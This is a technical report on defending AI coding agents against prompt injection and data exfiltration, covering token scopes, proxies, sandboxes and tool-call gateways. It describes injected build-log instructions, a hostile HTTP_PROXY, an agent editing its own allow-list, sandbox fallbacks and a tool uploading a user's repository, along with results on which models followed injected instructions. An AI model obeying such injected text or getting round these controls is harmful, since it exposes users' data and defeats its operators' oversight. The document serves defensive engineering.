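|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Audience | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Expiry | Pass | Pass | Not reached | Pass | Fail |
| Key | Pass | Pass | Not reached | Fail | Not reached |
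| Scope | Pass | Fail | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Answer | The record | 403 | 401 | 401 | 401 |

The kernel's allow-list would permit all five of these requests if they came from the sandbox, because it contains both services.

The build service can verify a JWT by itself with the authorization server's public keys. Some authorization servers instead issue an opaque token, a random string that the service can't interpret. The service then has to query the authorization server for the token's permissions, a step called introspection in OAuth. This adds a network call, but the result is up to date.

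### The confused deputy

The scope builds:read is still broad. The coding agent serves every team, so the company lets it read every team's builds, while Dana is allowed to see only the payments team's. If the build service checked only the agent's permissions, Dana could read another team's builds by asking the agent to fetch them. The agent would then be what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. With prompt injection, the person directing the agent may be a stranger who has no access to the company's systems and wrote one line in a build log.

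The remedy is to permit only the operations that the user, the agent and the task all allow. These operations are the intersection of the three allowed sets, U ∩ A ∩ T.

| | Read payments builds | Delete payments builds | Read other teams' builds | Publish packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana may (U) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The coding agent may (A) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Diagnosing build 4127 requires (T) | Yes | No | No | No |
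| Effective permission | Yes | No | No | No |

The authorization server can apply much of this when it issues the token, by granting no scope that the agent lacks. The build service has to apply the rest, because only it has data on which team owns build 4127. Kasselman and colleagues require services to use the identifiers of both the user and the agent when deciding whether to allow a request. With an impersonation token, the agent would have all of Dana's rights, including the right to delete.

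The task is the hardest of the three to specify because people describe tasks in ordinary language, and someone has to translate "find out why the build failed" into a set of operations. If the model does this, an injected instruction can influence which permissions it requests. It is safer for the operator to fix the scopes for each type of task in advance, so that a diagnosis session can never receive more than builds:read.

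An attacker can still misuse any permission in the intersection. An injected instruction could make the agent read other payments builds that Dana is allowed to see, and every check would pass. The egress filter limits where the agent can send what it has read.

### What a short lifetime is worth

If a thief copies a bearer token at a uniformly random moment in its lifetime, on average half the lifetime is left. That is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 2.5 minutes for a five-minute token.

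The advantage of the shorter token grows if the thief is slow. Someone who finds a token in a log file, for example, needs time to notice it. After a delay d that is shorter than L, the chance that the token still works is (L − d)/L. The average time of use, counting expired tokens as zero, is (L − d)²/2L. With a delay of four minutes:

| Credential | Average life left at theft | Chance that it works after 4 minutes | Average use after 4 minutes |
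|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute token | 2.5 minutes | 20% | 6 seconds |
| One-hour token | 30 minutes | 93% | 26 minutes |
| API key that the operator replaces yearly | 6 months | Almost 100% | 6 months |

These figures assume the token is stolen at a random moment. A program that copies each token as it arrives always gets the full lifetime, and it may need only one request. Hostile code that can keep requesting new tokens loses little when each one expires.

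An agent with five-minute tokens contacts the authorization server 12 times as often as one with hourly tokens, and it loses access within five minutes if that server fails. The operator therefore needs more than one authorization server. Five minutes still seems reasonable for an agent that reads untrusted text.

### Tying a token to a key

A sender-constrained token works only with a private key, so someone who copies only the token cannot use it. OAuth has two main ways to bind a token to a key.

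RFC 8705 defines certificate-bound tokens, such as Dana's, which contain a hash of the client's certificate. When the sidecar connects over mutual TLS, the build service hashes the sidecar's certificate and compares the result with the hash in the token. The TLS handshake has already proved that the sidecar holds the certificate's private key. Because the hash covers the certificate rather than the key, the sidecar has to obtain a new token each time SPIRE renews its certificate.

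The other method is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which RFC 9449 defines. The token contains a hash of the client's public key, and the client signs a small JWT, called a proof, for every request. The proof includes the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the access token. The service checks the signature and can refuse a proof whose number it has already received. DPoP works even when a load balancer terminates the TLS connection before the service, which would break the certificate check.

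A DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body, so a hostile intermediary could change it. Kasselman and colleagues describe an alternative based on HTTP Message Signatures, in which the client also signs a hash of the body. They warn that these signatures aren't tied to the encrypted connection, so a service has to guard against someone relaying a signed message. Short lifetimes, audience checks and unique numbers help.

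Neither method stops an attacker who can use the key. As with the SVID, hostile code can send its requests through the sidecar, which adds the token and the required signature, so the build service receives a valid proof. The same happens when a legitimate agent follows an injected instruction.

Binding still forces every request through the sidecar, where the company can log and limit it. To profit from stolen records, the attacker also has to get them past the egress filter. This is the clearest case of the two kinds of control strengthening each other.

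### Taking permission back

When the company retires an agent, the agent normally keeps its access until its existing credentials expire. Carleton bounds this delay at the remaining life of the last identity statement plus the life of any access token already issued. For the coding agent, both last five minutes. After the operator deletes the agent's registration entry, the agent can use its last JWT SVID for up to five minutes to obtain a token that lasts another five, so access ends within ten minutes. If the agent instead authenticated with an hour-long certificate and received five-minute bearer tokens, the bound would be 65 minutes.

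The operator can shorten this by blocking the agent's SPIFFE ID at the authorization server. The agent then has access only until its last access token expires, at most five minutes later. A build service that uses introspection can refuse even that token on the next request. Refresh tokens would undo much of the benefit, because a client can use one to get new access tokens for a long time. Carleton's draft forbids authorization servers from issuing them to agents.

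Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services also subscribe to security events through the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending notices such as "session revoked" or "risk level changed". A service that receives one must stop using cached decisions and tokens that are no longer valid. According to Carleton, however, there is not yet a signal for notifying an authorization server that an agent's identifier has been permanently retired.

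### Requests that pass through several services

The build service may consist of several programs, such as a front end, a database and a log store. The front end could pass Dana's access token to the others, but then any of them could leak it. Kasselman and colleagues give the example of an attacker who finds the token in a log file or crash dump and uses it to start a new request with different details.

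A transaction token avoids this. When the request for build 4127 arrives, the front end exchanges the access token for a short-lived token that applies to this one request. It contains Dana's identity, a unique transaction number and details such as the build number. The log store can then release the log of build 4127 and refuse any other. The front end does not accept the transaction token as an access token.

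*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes extra fields for requests that involve more than one agent. Each time an agent passes the work on, it asks the token service for a replacement token. The subject, the transaction number, the audience and the agent that obtained the original access token stay the same, while the scope can stay the same or narrow. The token service adds the current agent's name and adds one to a hop count, so that a service can refuse a request that has passed through too many agents.

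The record is accurate only if each agent requests a replacement token. If an agent skips this step, the next service receives a token that still names the previous agent as the current one. Services should therefore compare the agent named in the token with the caller's certificate. Transaction tokens are also meant for a single trust domain, so they suit programs within one company better than a chain of agents at several companies.

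### Delegation from one agent to another

The coding agent might start a sub-agent to search the log for the first error. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, Karthik Rampalli said that a sub-agent commonly uses the credentials of the agent that started it, so the service receiving its requests can't tell the two apart. The sub-agent also gets permissions it doesn't need.

With ordinary JWTs, the coding agent can't narrow its token for the sub-agent by itself, because the issuer's signature covers the whole token and any change makes it invalid. It has to ask the authorization server to exchange the token for a narrower one in the sub-agent's name.

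AIP (Agent Identity Protocol), which Prakash designed, lets the holder of a token narrow it without contacting a server. An AIP token for delegation is a chain of signed blocks. For this task it might contain:

```
Block 0, signed on Dana's behalf
  to:       coding agent
  may:      read builds, download packages
  limits:   3 delegations, 30 minutes

Block 1, signed by the coding agent
  to:       log-reading sub-agent
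  may:      read builds
  limits:   5 minutes
  purpose:  find the first error in build 4127
```

The build service verifies every signature and checks that the request satisfies every block, so a new block can only reduce what the token permits. If the coding agent wrote "delete builds" into block 1, a request to delete builds would still fail the check against block 0. When an agent finishes its work, it can append a final block with a hash of its result and the cost. This block is the agent's own account, which another party can check and countersign.

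Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes in Prakash's tests, and verifying a chain of five took less than a millisecond. In ten runs where one agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated to another, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average of 2.7 seconds, or less than 0.1% of the time.

The security results are weaker evidence. Prakash ran six types of attack 100 times each. AIP stopped all 600 attempts and plain JWTs stopped 400. The JWTs missed delegations beyond a maximum depth and delegations without a stated purpose. AIP itself introduces both rules, and an operator could add a depth limit to an OAuth deployment. The purpose rule checks only that the field isn't empty, so a hostile agent can write anything there. Spending limits also apply per token, so if an agent with a 50-cent limit delegates to ten sub-agents, each can receive the full 50 cents, and other software has to track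 the total.

Prakash also objects that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. That is true of an impersonation token, but RFC 8693 lets the authorization server nest earlier actors inside the act field. The main difference is that token exchange requires a network call to the authorization server for each delegation, which lets the server refuse or record it. AIP lets agents delegate without the server, so the operator may not learn of a delegation until a service verifies the chain. Token exchange seems the better choice for agents inside one company, since the company already runs the server. AIP is more useful when a task crosses companies that don't share one.

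### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server provides tools, and a client inside the agent's software calls them. A local server runs as a child process on the user's machine, while a remote server is a network service and needs to authenticate its callers.

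*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how MCP's authentication rules changed. The first version did not require authentication. In March 2025 the specification adopted OAuth 2.1 for servers that authorise clients over HTTP, and in June 2025 it began to require servers to check the token's audience. A November 2025 revision changed how clients should identify themselves to an authorization server.

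If the company offered its build service as a remote MCP server, the first call would go as follows:

1. The client calls the server without a token and gets a 401 with the location of a description of the server. The description names the authorization server.
2. The client invents a one-time secret and sends the user's browser to the authorization server with a hash of that secret and the address of the build service.
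3. Dana logs in and approves. Her browser returns to the client with a short code.
4. The client sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server, which checks the secret against the hash and issues a token for the build service.

The hash and secret, together called PKCE, make a stolen code useless without the secret. MCP relies on PKCE because many clients run on users' own machines, where they can't keep a permanent password safe.

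Many MCP servers also hold tokens for other services. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found that 81 are also clients of an outside service, such as a code host. Such a server can become a confused deputy if it mixes up which client a user approved, because one client could then act on another user's account. The server should tie each outside approval to the user and client that requested it, and obtain a separate token for the outside service. Kasselman and colleagues call forwarding the agent's token an anti-pattern, and a service that checks the token's audience correctly would reject it anyway.

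All 119 servers had at least one authentication flaw, for a total of 325. Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of the servers. The sample leaves out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, so these figures probably overstate the problem for internal services. Dynamic client registration lets a client register itself without an administrator, which is convenient when thousands of different programs may connect, but it also lets strangers register. Under the November 2025 revision, the preferred method is for a client to publish its details at a web address it controls and use that address as its identifier. A company that already issues SPIFFE IDs can turn self-registration off and accept only agents it knows.

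### How many tools still use static keys

The best figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who found 7,973 live MCP servers on the open internet. Of these, 40.55% had no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29.00% used static tokens or API keys. Nearly half of the servers that authenticate callers therefore use static credentials. Most of the servers without authentication that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anybody access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names and addresses.

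*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a worse result from a smaller sample, with 380 of 414 tested servers lacking OAuth. Some had a static token that was predictable or empty. In a larger pool of 640 servers, the researchers counted 687 tools that offered shell command execution without requiring a credential. The two studies used different sampling methods, so the difference between their results doesn't show a change over time.

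Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, examined which credentials MCP servers themselves use to reach other services. About 53% of 5,205 open-source projects relied on API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Of the projects with API keys, 79% read them from environment variables. Skverer works for a company that sells credential management. A language model classified the projects from their README files and couldn't identify the credential type for 26.4% of them, so these figures are rough estimates.

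Developers sometimes choose static keys out of carelessness, but Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many services don't support OAuth, so a tool that connects to them has to ask the user for a key. Such a key fails most of the five checks because it usually has no audience, doesn't expire within the task and isn't linked to a private key. An operator who can't avoid using one can at least keep it in a proxy outside the sandbox, give it the narrowest permissions the service offers, and replace it often.

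### The IETF's draft for AI agents

The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues combines most of these pieces in one design. Four engineers from Defakto Security, Amazon, Zscaler and Ping Identity published the first version in March 2026, and authors from OpenAI and Okta had joined by the July version. The draft treats an agent as a workload and defines no new protocol. An agent gets a SPIFFE-style identifier and a short-lived credential that proves it. The agent authenticates with mutual TLS or signed messages, obtains permission through OAuth, and loses that permission through shared security signals. Prakash found the authorization section marked as unfinished in an early version, but the July version covers user approval, token exchange, transaction tokens and cross-domain access.

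The draft calls static API keys an antipattern for agent identity because they aren't tied to a cryptographic key pair, don't identify the caller, tend to last a long time and are hard to replace. If a user approves a sensitive action in the agent's own interface, the authorization server still has to issue a matching grant, because the draft doesn't count that approval as authorization.

Reactions in WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity, were mostly favourable. In June, Yaron Sheffer supported the draft but complained that it felt like a "shopping list of standards" and didn't make clear how WIMSE's mechanisms and OAuth fit together, according to the minutes in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026). At the July meeting, one participant opposed adoption for now because the draft conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload. The group has since adopted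 the draft, and by 9 September 2026 the IETF listed it as replaced by draft-ietf-wimse-aims. It is still a work in progress, not a standard.

In the July draft, approval in the middle of a task still needs more design, because the existing protocol for asking a user in the background requires the client to start the process. The draft also leaves out policy formats, compliance criteria and how to turn a task described in ordinary language into a list of permissions. Even if the company follows every recommendation, it still has to decide for itself that diagnosing a failed build requires only builds:read.

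## Egress proxies that check requests and hold credentials

The company runs the build service, so it can make the service check every token and enforce builds:read. Many outside services don't offer permissions this narrow. One key may allow reading, writing and deleting, and the company can't change that. The kernel's allow-list can't permit reading while blocking deletion, because both use the same address. An egress proxy that reads each request can distinguish them.

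For the coding agent, the proxy's rules might be:

```
builds.internal
    method       GET
    path         /builds/<number>
    parameters   none
    body         empty
    rate         60 requests a minute

packages.internal
    method       GET
    path         /libraries/<name>/<version>
    parameters   none
    body         empty
    rate         600 requests a minute

anything else    refuse
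```

HTTP methods distinguish reading from deleting only by convention. GraphQL APIs usually receive both reads and writes as POST requests to a single path, so the proxy has to parse the body to find the operation. The proxy must also interpret each path exactly as the service does. The safest approach is to accept only one plain path format, such as a word and a number, and refuse all others.

When an agent has to upload data, the operator can use the rules on body size and request rate to limit how much leaves. If the rules allow 2 kilobytes per request and 60 requests a minute, the agent can send at most 120 kilobytes a minute in request bodies.

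Roy and Narang's *AI Agent Governance* describes a case from July 2026 in which upload volume would have revealed that data was leaking. A researcher intercepted the traffic of the coding agent Grok Build and found that the program was uploading the user's repository in the background. About 5.1 GiB of a 12 GB repository had left the machine when the capture ended. In a follow-up test, the upload included files that the agent had been told not to read, because the software around the model did the uploading and the instructions had no effect on it. The data went to Google Cloud Storage, which a developer's allow-list may well include, but a limit on upload volume would have stopped most of it. The researcher later reported that whole-repository uploads had ended on 13 July.

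### Reading encrypted requests

A proxy normally relays HTTPS as encrypted bytes and can read only the destination. To read the request, it has to be one end of the encrypted connection. This is called TLS interception, and it works because the operator controls which certificate authorities the sandboxed programs trust.

Cloudflare, a company that runs a large content-delivery network, also rents out sandboxes for agents. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* describes a scheme in which every sandbox has a certificate authority of its own. A request to GitHub goes like this:

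1. When the sandbox starts, a sidecar process outside it generates a key pair for a new certificate authority. The private key never leaves the sidecar, and no other sandbox uses it.
2. The platform puts the authority's certificate in the sandbox. It also adjusts the settings of common programs, including curl, Git, Node.js and Python's requests library, so that they trust it.
3. curl opens a connection to github.com. The platform diverts the connection to the proxy, even if curl has no proxy settings.
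4. The proxy reads github.com in the ClientHello, makes a certificate for that name, signs it with the sandbox's authority and completes the handshake. curl accepts the certificate.
5. The proxy decrypts the request and applies its rules.
6. If the rules permit the request, the proxy opens a second TLS connection to the real github.com, checks the certificate there, and sends the request on. The reply returns through both connections.

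Any intercepting proxy works roughly this way from step 3 on. In step 6, the proxy must check GitHub's own certificate, because curl no longer can. If the proxy skipped that check, an impostor on the outside network could read everything the agent sent to GitHub.

Cloudflare gives each sandbox its own certificate authority, which limits the damage from a stolen key. A thief with one sandbox's key could impersonate websites only to programs in that sandbox, and only until the sandbox stopped. Many companies install one authority on all their machines, so a thief with its key could impersonate any website to any of them.

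Interception also makes the proxy a more valuable target. Freestyle, another sandbox provider, warns that inspecting HTTPS gives the inspecting machine plaintext credentials, cookies and request bodies. The proxy is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and CNCF notes that operators have to secure and monitor it like any other component. They can reduce exposure by running nothing else alongside the proxy and by logging the method, path and decision but not bodies or credentials.

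Some programs reject the proxy's certificate. Some use their own list of certificate authorities instead of the system's, so the operator has to add the proxy's authority to that list separately. Others use certificate pinning, accepting only a certificate or key that their developer chose in advance. sandbox0's *Network Policy*, the documentation of a similar service, lists pinning as unsupported, along with language runtimes that don't trust the injected authority.

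A refused certificate breaks the connection, which is safe but inconvenient, so the operator may be tempted to exempt the site from interception. If the operator does so, the proxy can check only the site's name and can't add a credential to the request. The operator should assume that the agent can do anything an exempted site allows.

Interception may be unnecessary for services that the company runs. The coding agent can send its proxy an unencrypted request over a private link inside the company's cluster, and the proxy can use mutual TLS to connect to the service.

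Interception can also be off without anyone noticing. According to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, HTTPS interception is off by default in its general-purpose containers but on by default in its agent sandboxes. A rule that allows only GET requests would therefore have no effect on HTTPS requests from a container with the default setting. Cloudflare's proxy handles only HTTP and HTTPS on ports 80 and 443. Traffic to other ports bypasses the rules, so the developer has to block it by turning off general internet access.

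### Adding credentials outside the sandbox

A proxy that can change a request can also add a secret to it, so the agent never holds the secret. This is called credential injection. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) introduces it as a feature of outbound Workers, small programs that handle a sandbox's outgoing requests and run on the same machine as the sandbox but outside it.

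Cloudflare compares this with two other ways to avoid leaving an API token in the sandbox. Many services don't accept workload identity tokens, so the platform has to build its own token exchange. A custom proxy can work with any service, but routing all of a sandbox's traffic through one is hard.

An outbound Worker for a company's private code host might do the following, in pseudocode that combines two of Cloudflare's examples:

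```
function handle_request(request, sandbox_id):
    if request.method is not GET:
        log(request)
        return 405                      # method not allowed
    key = KEYS.get(sandbox_id)
    request.headers["x-auth-token"] = key
    return forward(request)
```

The agent sends a request without a credential. If the request is a GET, the Worker looks up the key for this sandbox, adds it and forwards the request. It refuses all other requests. The platform supplies the sandbox's ID, so code in one sandbox can't use another's key by claiming its ID. If the operator replaces a key, the next request uses the new one without any change in the sandbox.

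The function that adds a credential to a request should also check the request. In Cloudflare's system, a function for a particular host takes precedence over the general one for all hosts. If a developer writes a general function that permits only GET and a separate one that adds a token for github.com, requests to GitHub go to the second function, which would forward a DELETE with the token attached.

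Injection doesn't suit every program. sandbox0 excludes older applications that must read a fixed key from a file or the environment. If a program only requires that some key be present, the operator can supply a placeholder for the proxy to replace.

GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, takes the other approach in its agent jobs, called flows. GitLab's list of a flow's environment variables includes an OAuth token of the user who started the flow, a Git password and a token for GitLab's agent service. Code that the agent runs may be able to read these credentials, so GitLab has to rely on their limited permissions and on the filter that controls where they can be sent.

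Injected code can still use the proxy's credential for anything the proxy permits, as with the sender-constrained tokens that a sidecar holds, but it can't keep the credential or use it from elsewhere. The proxy should also discard any credential the agent supplies, so that every request to a permitted service runs under an account the company chose. A service that repeats request headers in its replies would return the credential to the sandbox, so the operator should block those paths or have the proxy remove the credential from replies.

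Cloudflare lets trusted code change the rules while a sandbox runs. In its example, a sandbox may contact github.com and npmjs.org while it installs libraries, and then loses all HTTP access. Open connections pick up the new rules without breaking. The coding agent's operator could use this to cut off access to packages.internal before the agent reads its first build log. If the log contained a hidden instruction, the agent could then reach only one service instead of two.

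### How three platforms compare

GitLab, Docker and Microsoft Foundry can all restrict where an agent connects. GitLab uses Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime (SRT), which starts other programs with limited network and file access. Docker runs coding agents in sandboxes on developers' machines and in its own cloud. Foundry hosts agents that customers build. The table draws on GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, Docker's documentation, and Imam's *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (2026).

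| | GitLab with SRT | Docker Sandboxes | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check runs | In the job's own container, around the agent | In a network proxy for each sandbox | In Foundry's runtime, outside the agent's code |
| What it inspects | Domain | Host and port | Hostname, in Imam's example |
| Who can change the rules | Group owners and administrators; also projects, if those permit it | The developer, unless the organisation sets central rules | Anyone with permission to write the account's policies |
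| What happens without it | The agent runs unrestricted, with a warning, unless an owner has made the sandbox compulsory | An agent that the developer starts outside a sandbox has the machine's normal access | The agent's own code decides where it connects |

All three apply rules based on destination, so they don't distinguish a read from a deletion on the same host. An operator who needs that distinction has to add a proxy with finer rules or rely on the service's own tokens.

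Docker's *Policies* describes three starting points for developers. "Open" has no restrictions. "Balanced" permits only a list of AI providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services. "Locked Down" blocks everything, including the model API the agent needs to work. For the coding agent, the operator should start from Locked Down and add the destinations the agent needs, since most of the Balanced list is irrelevant to diagnosing builds.

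A developer's own settings aren't enough for a whole company, because a rule on one laptop may be missing on the next. When an organisation sets rules centrally, Docker gives them precedence over local ones. Roy and Narang describe central controls on network destinations, files, credentials, and access to MCP tools. They also note that restricting the destination doesn't control how the service there handles the data.

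GitLab has two modes for combining central and project rules. In flexible mode, a project can add domains to the administrator's allow-list. In strict mode, GitLab ignores the project's additions, but the project can still block more domains. Strict mode works like a delegated token, whose permissions a later holder can narrow but not widen.

Projects keep their rules in agent-config.yml, a file inside the repository that the agent may be editing. An agent that could change this file on its own could extend its allow-list. GitLab reads the file only from the repository's default branch, so a change takes effect only after somebody merges it. GitLab advises companies to protect that branch and require approval from named reviewers. In flexible mode, those reviewers effectively administer the agent's network access.

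Projects can also turn on a list of more than 100 recommended domains, including code hosts, package registries and the public storage services of Amazon and Google. GitLab leaves it off by default and warns that an agent could send data out through some of these domains.

### Flows that ran without the sandbox

GitLab applies the sandbox only if three conditions hold: the container image includes SRT, the session runs on a runner (a machine that executes jobs), and the job is allowed to create the namespaces that SRT needs. Originally, if any condition failed, GitLab ran the flow anyway, with a warning in the job log that SRT couldn't create the sandbox and was "running command directly". The allow-list no longer applied, so the agent could connect to anything its runner could reach.

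The design kept work going, and developers could learn from the log what had happened. But people have little reason to read the log of a successful job, and the administrator's settings page would still show a strict allow-list while some flows ran without restriction.

The sandbox became generally available in GitLab 18.8. GitLab added rules for individual projects in 18.10 and central rules in 18.11. In 19.6, it added the setting "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes a job fail if SRT is missing or can't create the sandbox. Projects can't turn the setting off in their configuration files. It is off by default, so flows still run without the sandbox when it is unavailable, unless a group owner or administrator has turned the setting on.

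Even then, GitLab doesn't promise isolation for every project. The requirement checks that a program called srt is present in the job. A project that supplies its own image or setup script also supplies srt, so the project's maintainers decide what the program does. GitLab recommends a second control where the jobs run, such as a firewall on the runner's host or a Kubernetes NetworkPolicy.

That recommendation seems right for any check that starts inside the agent's own container. The outer filter can be cruder than the inner one, because it only has to limit a job without SRT to access the company could tolerate. Where a platform can refuse to start an unprotected agent, it should do so by default. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes one such configuration of its NemoClaw sandbox, which doesn't start if the software can't enforce its Landlock rules.

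### From audit to enforcement

An operator who turns on a strict allow-list without preparation will probably break something, because few people know every server their software contacts. An audit mode helps by letting every connection through and recording those the rules would have refused.

Imam shows the change from audit to enforcement in Foundry with an invoice agent that needs a finance API and a vendor API. In shortened form, the first version of its policy is:

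```
basePolicyName      Microsoft.DefaultV2
mode                Blocking
egressPolicy
    mode            Audit
    defaultAction   Deny
    rules           allow finance.contoso.example
                    allow vendors.contoso.example
```

The operator attaches this policy to the agent, has the agent do its ordinary work in a test environment, and examines the calls. Imam recommends starting with exact hostnames so that a reviewer doesn't have to work out what a wildcard covers. The operator then changes the network mode to Enforced and tests one permitted and one forbidden destination.

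This policy's outer mode is set to "Blocking", but the inner mode controls the network and is set to Audit. A reviewer who read only the first lines might wrongly believe that the policy already blocked forbidden connections. Enforced mode still allows the connections that Foundry itself needs, so a default of "Deny" covers the agent's application traffic but not all traffic. Microsoft released the feature as a preview in September 2026 and doesn't intend it for production use.

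Audit mode offers no protection, so operators should use it with test data and for a limited time. A person also needs to review the record. If an injected instruction makes the agent contact an attacker's server during the trial, that server will appear in the record, and a script that turned the record into an allow-list would approve it. A short trial also misses rare tasks. If the invoice agent contacts a tax service once a quarter, the operator may learn of it only when enforcement blocks the call, but that failure is easy to notice and fix.

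Before any sandbox starts, a developer can check whether the current policy would permit a host, as Docker's *Local policy* describes. This catches mistyped rules but doesn't show whether the sandbox enforces them. To test enforcement, the developer has to attempt the connection from inside the sandbox and then read the log of decisions, which is the method Docker gives for its cloud sandboxes.

### Shutting out an unverified proxy

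An egress proxy protects the company only if the agent sends its requests through it. Suppose a library the coding agent installed sets HTTP_PROXY to 203.0.113.9, the address of a stranger's proxy. Every program in the sandbox that reads the variable would then try to send its requests there. The stranger could read them, alter the replies and pass traffic on to any server on the internet. Such a proxy is unverified, meaning that the operator hasn't approved it and it can't prove an approved identity.

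To shut it out, the company runs a private proxy for each session, in a pod separate from the agent's. The proxy replaces the sidecar and holds the session's certificate, private key and access token. The kernel rules become:

```
the sandbox may connect to
    (TCP, 10.20.0.40, 8080)         # this session's proxy

the proxy may connect to
    (TCP, 10.20.0.11, 443)          # builds.internal
    (TCP, 10.20.0.12, 443)          # packages.internal
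    (TCP, 10.20.0.20, 443)          # the authorization server
    (UDP and TCP, 10.20.0.53, 53)   # the company's DNS resolver
```

The sandbox's list of allowed destinations now has one entry, the proxy. It no longer needs the DNS resolver, because a program that uses a proxy sends it the hostname and the proxy does the lookup. The agent's code therefore can't send data out through DNS. The proxy's pod accepts connections only from this session's sandbox, so another agent can't use the proxy's identity.

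The proxy and the build service check each other's identity through mutual TLS. The build service accepts only SPIFFE IDs under `/agents/coding-agent/`, and the proxy accepts only the build service's ID. The build service also requires an access token bound to the proxy's certificate. The sandbox contains neither the token nor the key.

Three requests show how the parts work together. In the first, the agent reads build 4127. In the second, a program in the sandbox tries to use the stranger's proxy. In the third, the agent follows an instruction in the build log to delete the build.

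| Point of control | Read build 4127 | Connect to the proxy at 203.0.113.9 | Delete build 4127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, at the sandbox | Allows the connection to 10.20.0.40 | Refuses the connection | Allows the connection to 10.20.0.40 |
| Proxy's request rules | Permit GET on this path | Not reached | Refuse DELETE with a 403 and log it |
| Proxy's credentials | Adds the access token | Not reached | Not reached |
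| Mutual TLS | Both sides accept | Not reached | Not reached |
| Build service's token checks | Pass | Not reached | Not reached |
| Outcome | The agent gets the record | The program gets a connection error | The agent gets a 403 |

To read the build record, curl sends the proxy an ordinary request for `http://builds.internal/builds/4127`. The proxy checks the request, removes any credential that came with it, looks up the address and opens the encrypted connection. It then adds Dana's five-minute token and returns the record to curl, so the agent gets the record without seeing any secrets.

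In the second case, changing the HTTP_PROXY variable only cuts off network access for programs that rely on it. The operator should treat the refused connection as a warning, because the agent's work never requires connecting to an outside address.

The deletion request reaches the proxy because the kernel can't distinguish it from the read. If the proxy's rule were too broad, the request would go on to the build service, which would also return 403 because the token permits only `builds:read`. The two checks are most useful when different people maintain them, so that one mistake doesn't weaken both.

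Each part limits the harm from some failures of the others. Without the kernel's filter, a program in the sandbox could reach the stranger's proxy. That proxy couldn't call the build service without the session's key and token, but it could collect whatever the program sent it, including source code, so identity checks don't replace the filter. If the token leaked, a thief on another machine couldn't use it without the private key.

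If the approved proxy stops, the sandbox loses all network access because it has no direct route to fall back on. The arrangement therefore fails closed without any extra setting. In exchange, the company must accept lower availability and run one proxy per session. A compromised proxy would be serious, since it holds everything needed to act as that session. The kernel rules would still restrict its connections, and its token would still be limited in scope.

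### Authorising each tool call

The proxy's rules apply to HTTP requests, and by the time a request arrives, the reason for it is gone. Dana may have asked the agent for the record of build 4127, or a line in a log may have done so. Kodathala's *aiAuthZ* works at an earlier point. It places a gateway outside the agent's host that authorises each tool call and links it to a message from a verified user:

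1. The user's software signs every message to the agent with HMAC-SHA256, a hash that depends on a secret key which the user shares with the gateway. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a random number for single use.
2. The gateway checks the signature, refuses a message more than 300 seconds old by default, and refuses a repeated number. It ties the session to that user and records the message as the session's current one.
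3. When the model calls a tool, the agent's software sends the call to the gateway with the identifier of the current message.
4. The gateway checks whether the user's role may use the tool. It then checks the arguments, such as file paths, web addresses, recipients of messages and the size of a write, and applies a rate limit.
5. It records the decision in a log where each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so a later change is detectable. It then allows or refuses the call before the tool runs.

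The agent can't read or change the policy. API keys stay on the gateway, and the agent refers to them by name. The gateway can fill in the real key when it forwards a call, but only after authorising the call.

The gateway takes the user's identity from the signature, so build-log text attributed to an administrator does not change what the agent is allowed to do. The protection is weaker if the injected instruction is to do something Dana is allowed to do herself, because only the limits on arguments and rate can then block it.

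Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from Agents of Chaos, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had email, files and shell access. Each model faced each attack five times and was counted as attempting it if it made even one dangerous tool call. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. The other models that completed the test refused between 38% and 75% of them, and the most expensive of these models, Claude Opus 4.8, refused half. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool. The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide on a call, while the models took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds to respond.

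The zero is less impressive than it sounds because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners and the test treated every caller as a non-owner, so the gateway was bound to refuse. Kodathala acknowledges this and argues that the useful result is consistency, since the outcome no longer depends on the model. A test with long documents supports this argument. One model refused an instruction to send data out when the text had 500 tokens but attempted it at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000. Four of the five models made a total of 12 attempts in this test, and the gateway blocked them all.

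The same study also compared designs on nine cases, which helps show what signed messages add. The full system blocked all nine. A version that checked arguments but not the user's identity blocked four. It missed the other five because an impostor used a tool that the real owner also needed. A version with only delegation tokens, in the style of Prakash's AIP, blocked none, but AIP is designed to work with a separate policy engine that checks arguments. Kodathala rebuilt the logic of the rival designs instead of running their original code.

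In the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, the gateway permitted payments only to known recipients. It blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but also a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 100% to 80%. The gateway had little to prevent, because neither of the two models tested had let an attack succeed even without a defence. Kodathala attributes the blocked calls to the list of recipients. Signed messages did not help block them, since the injected instruction and the user had the same identity.

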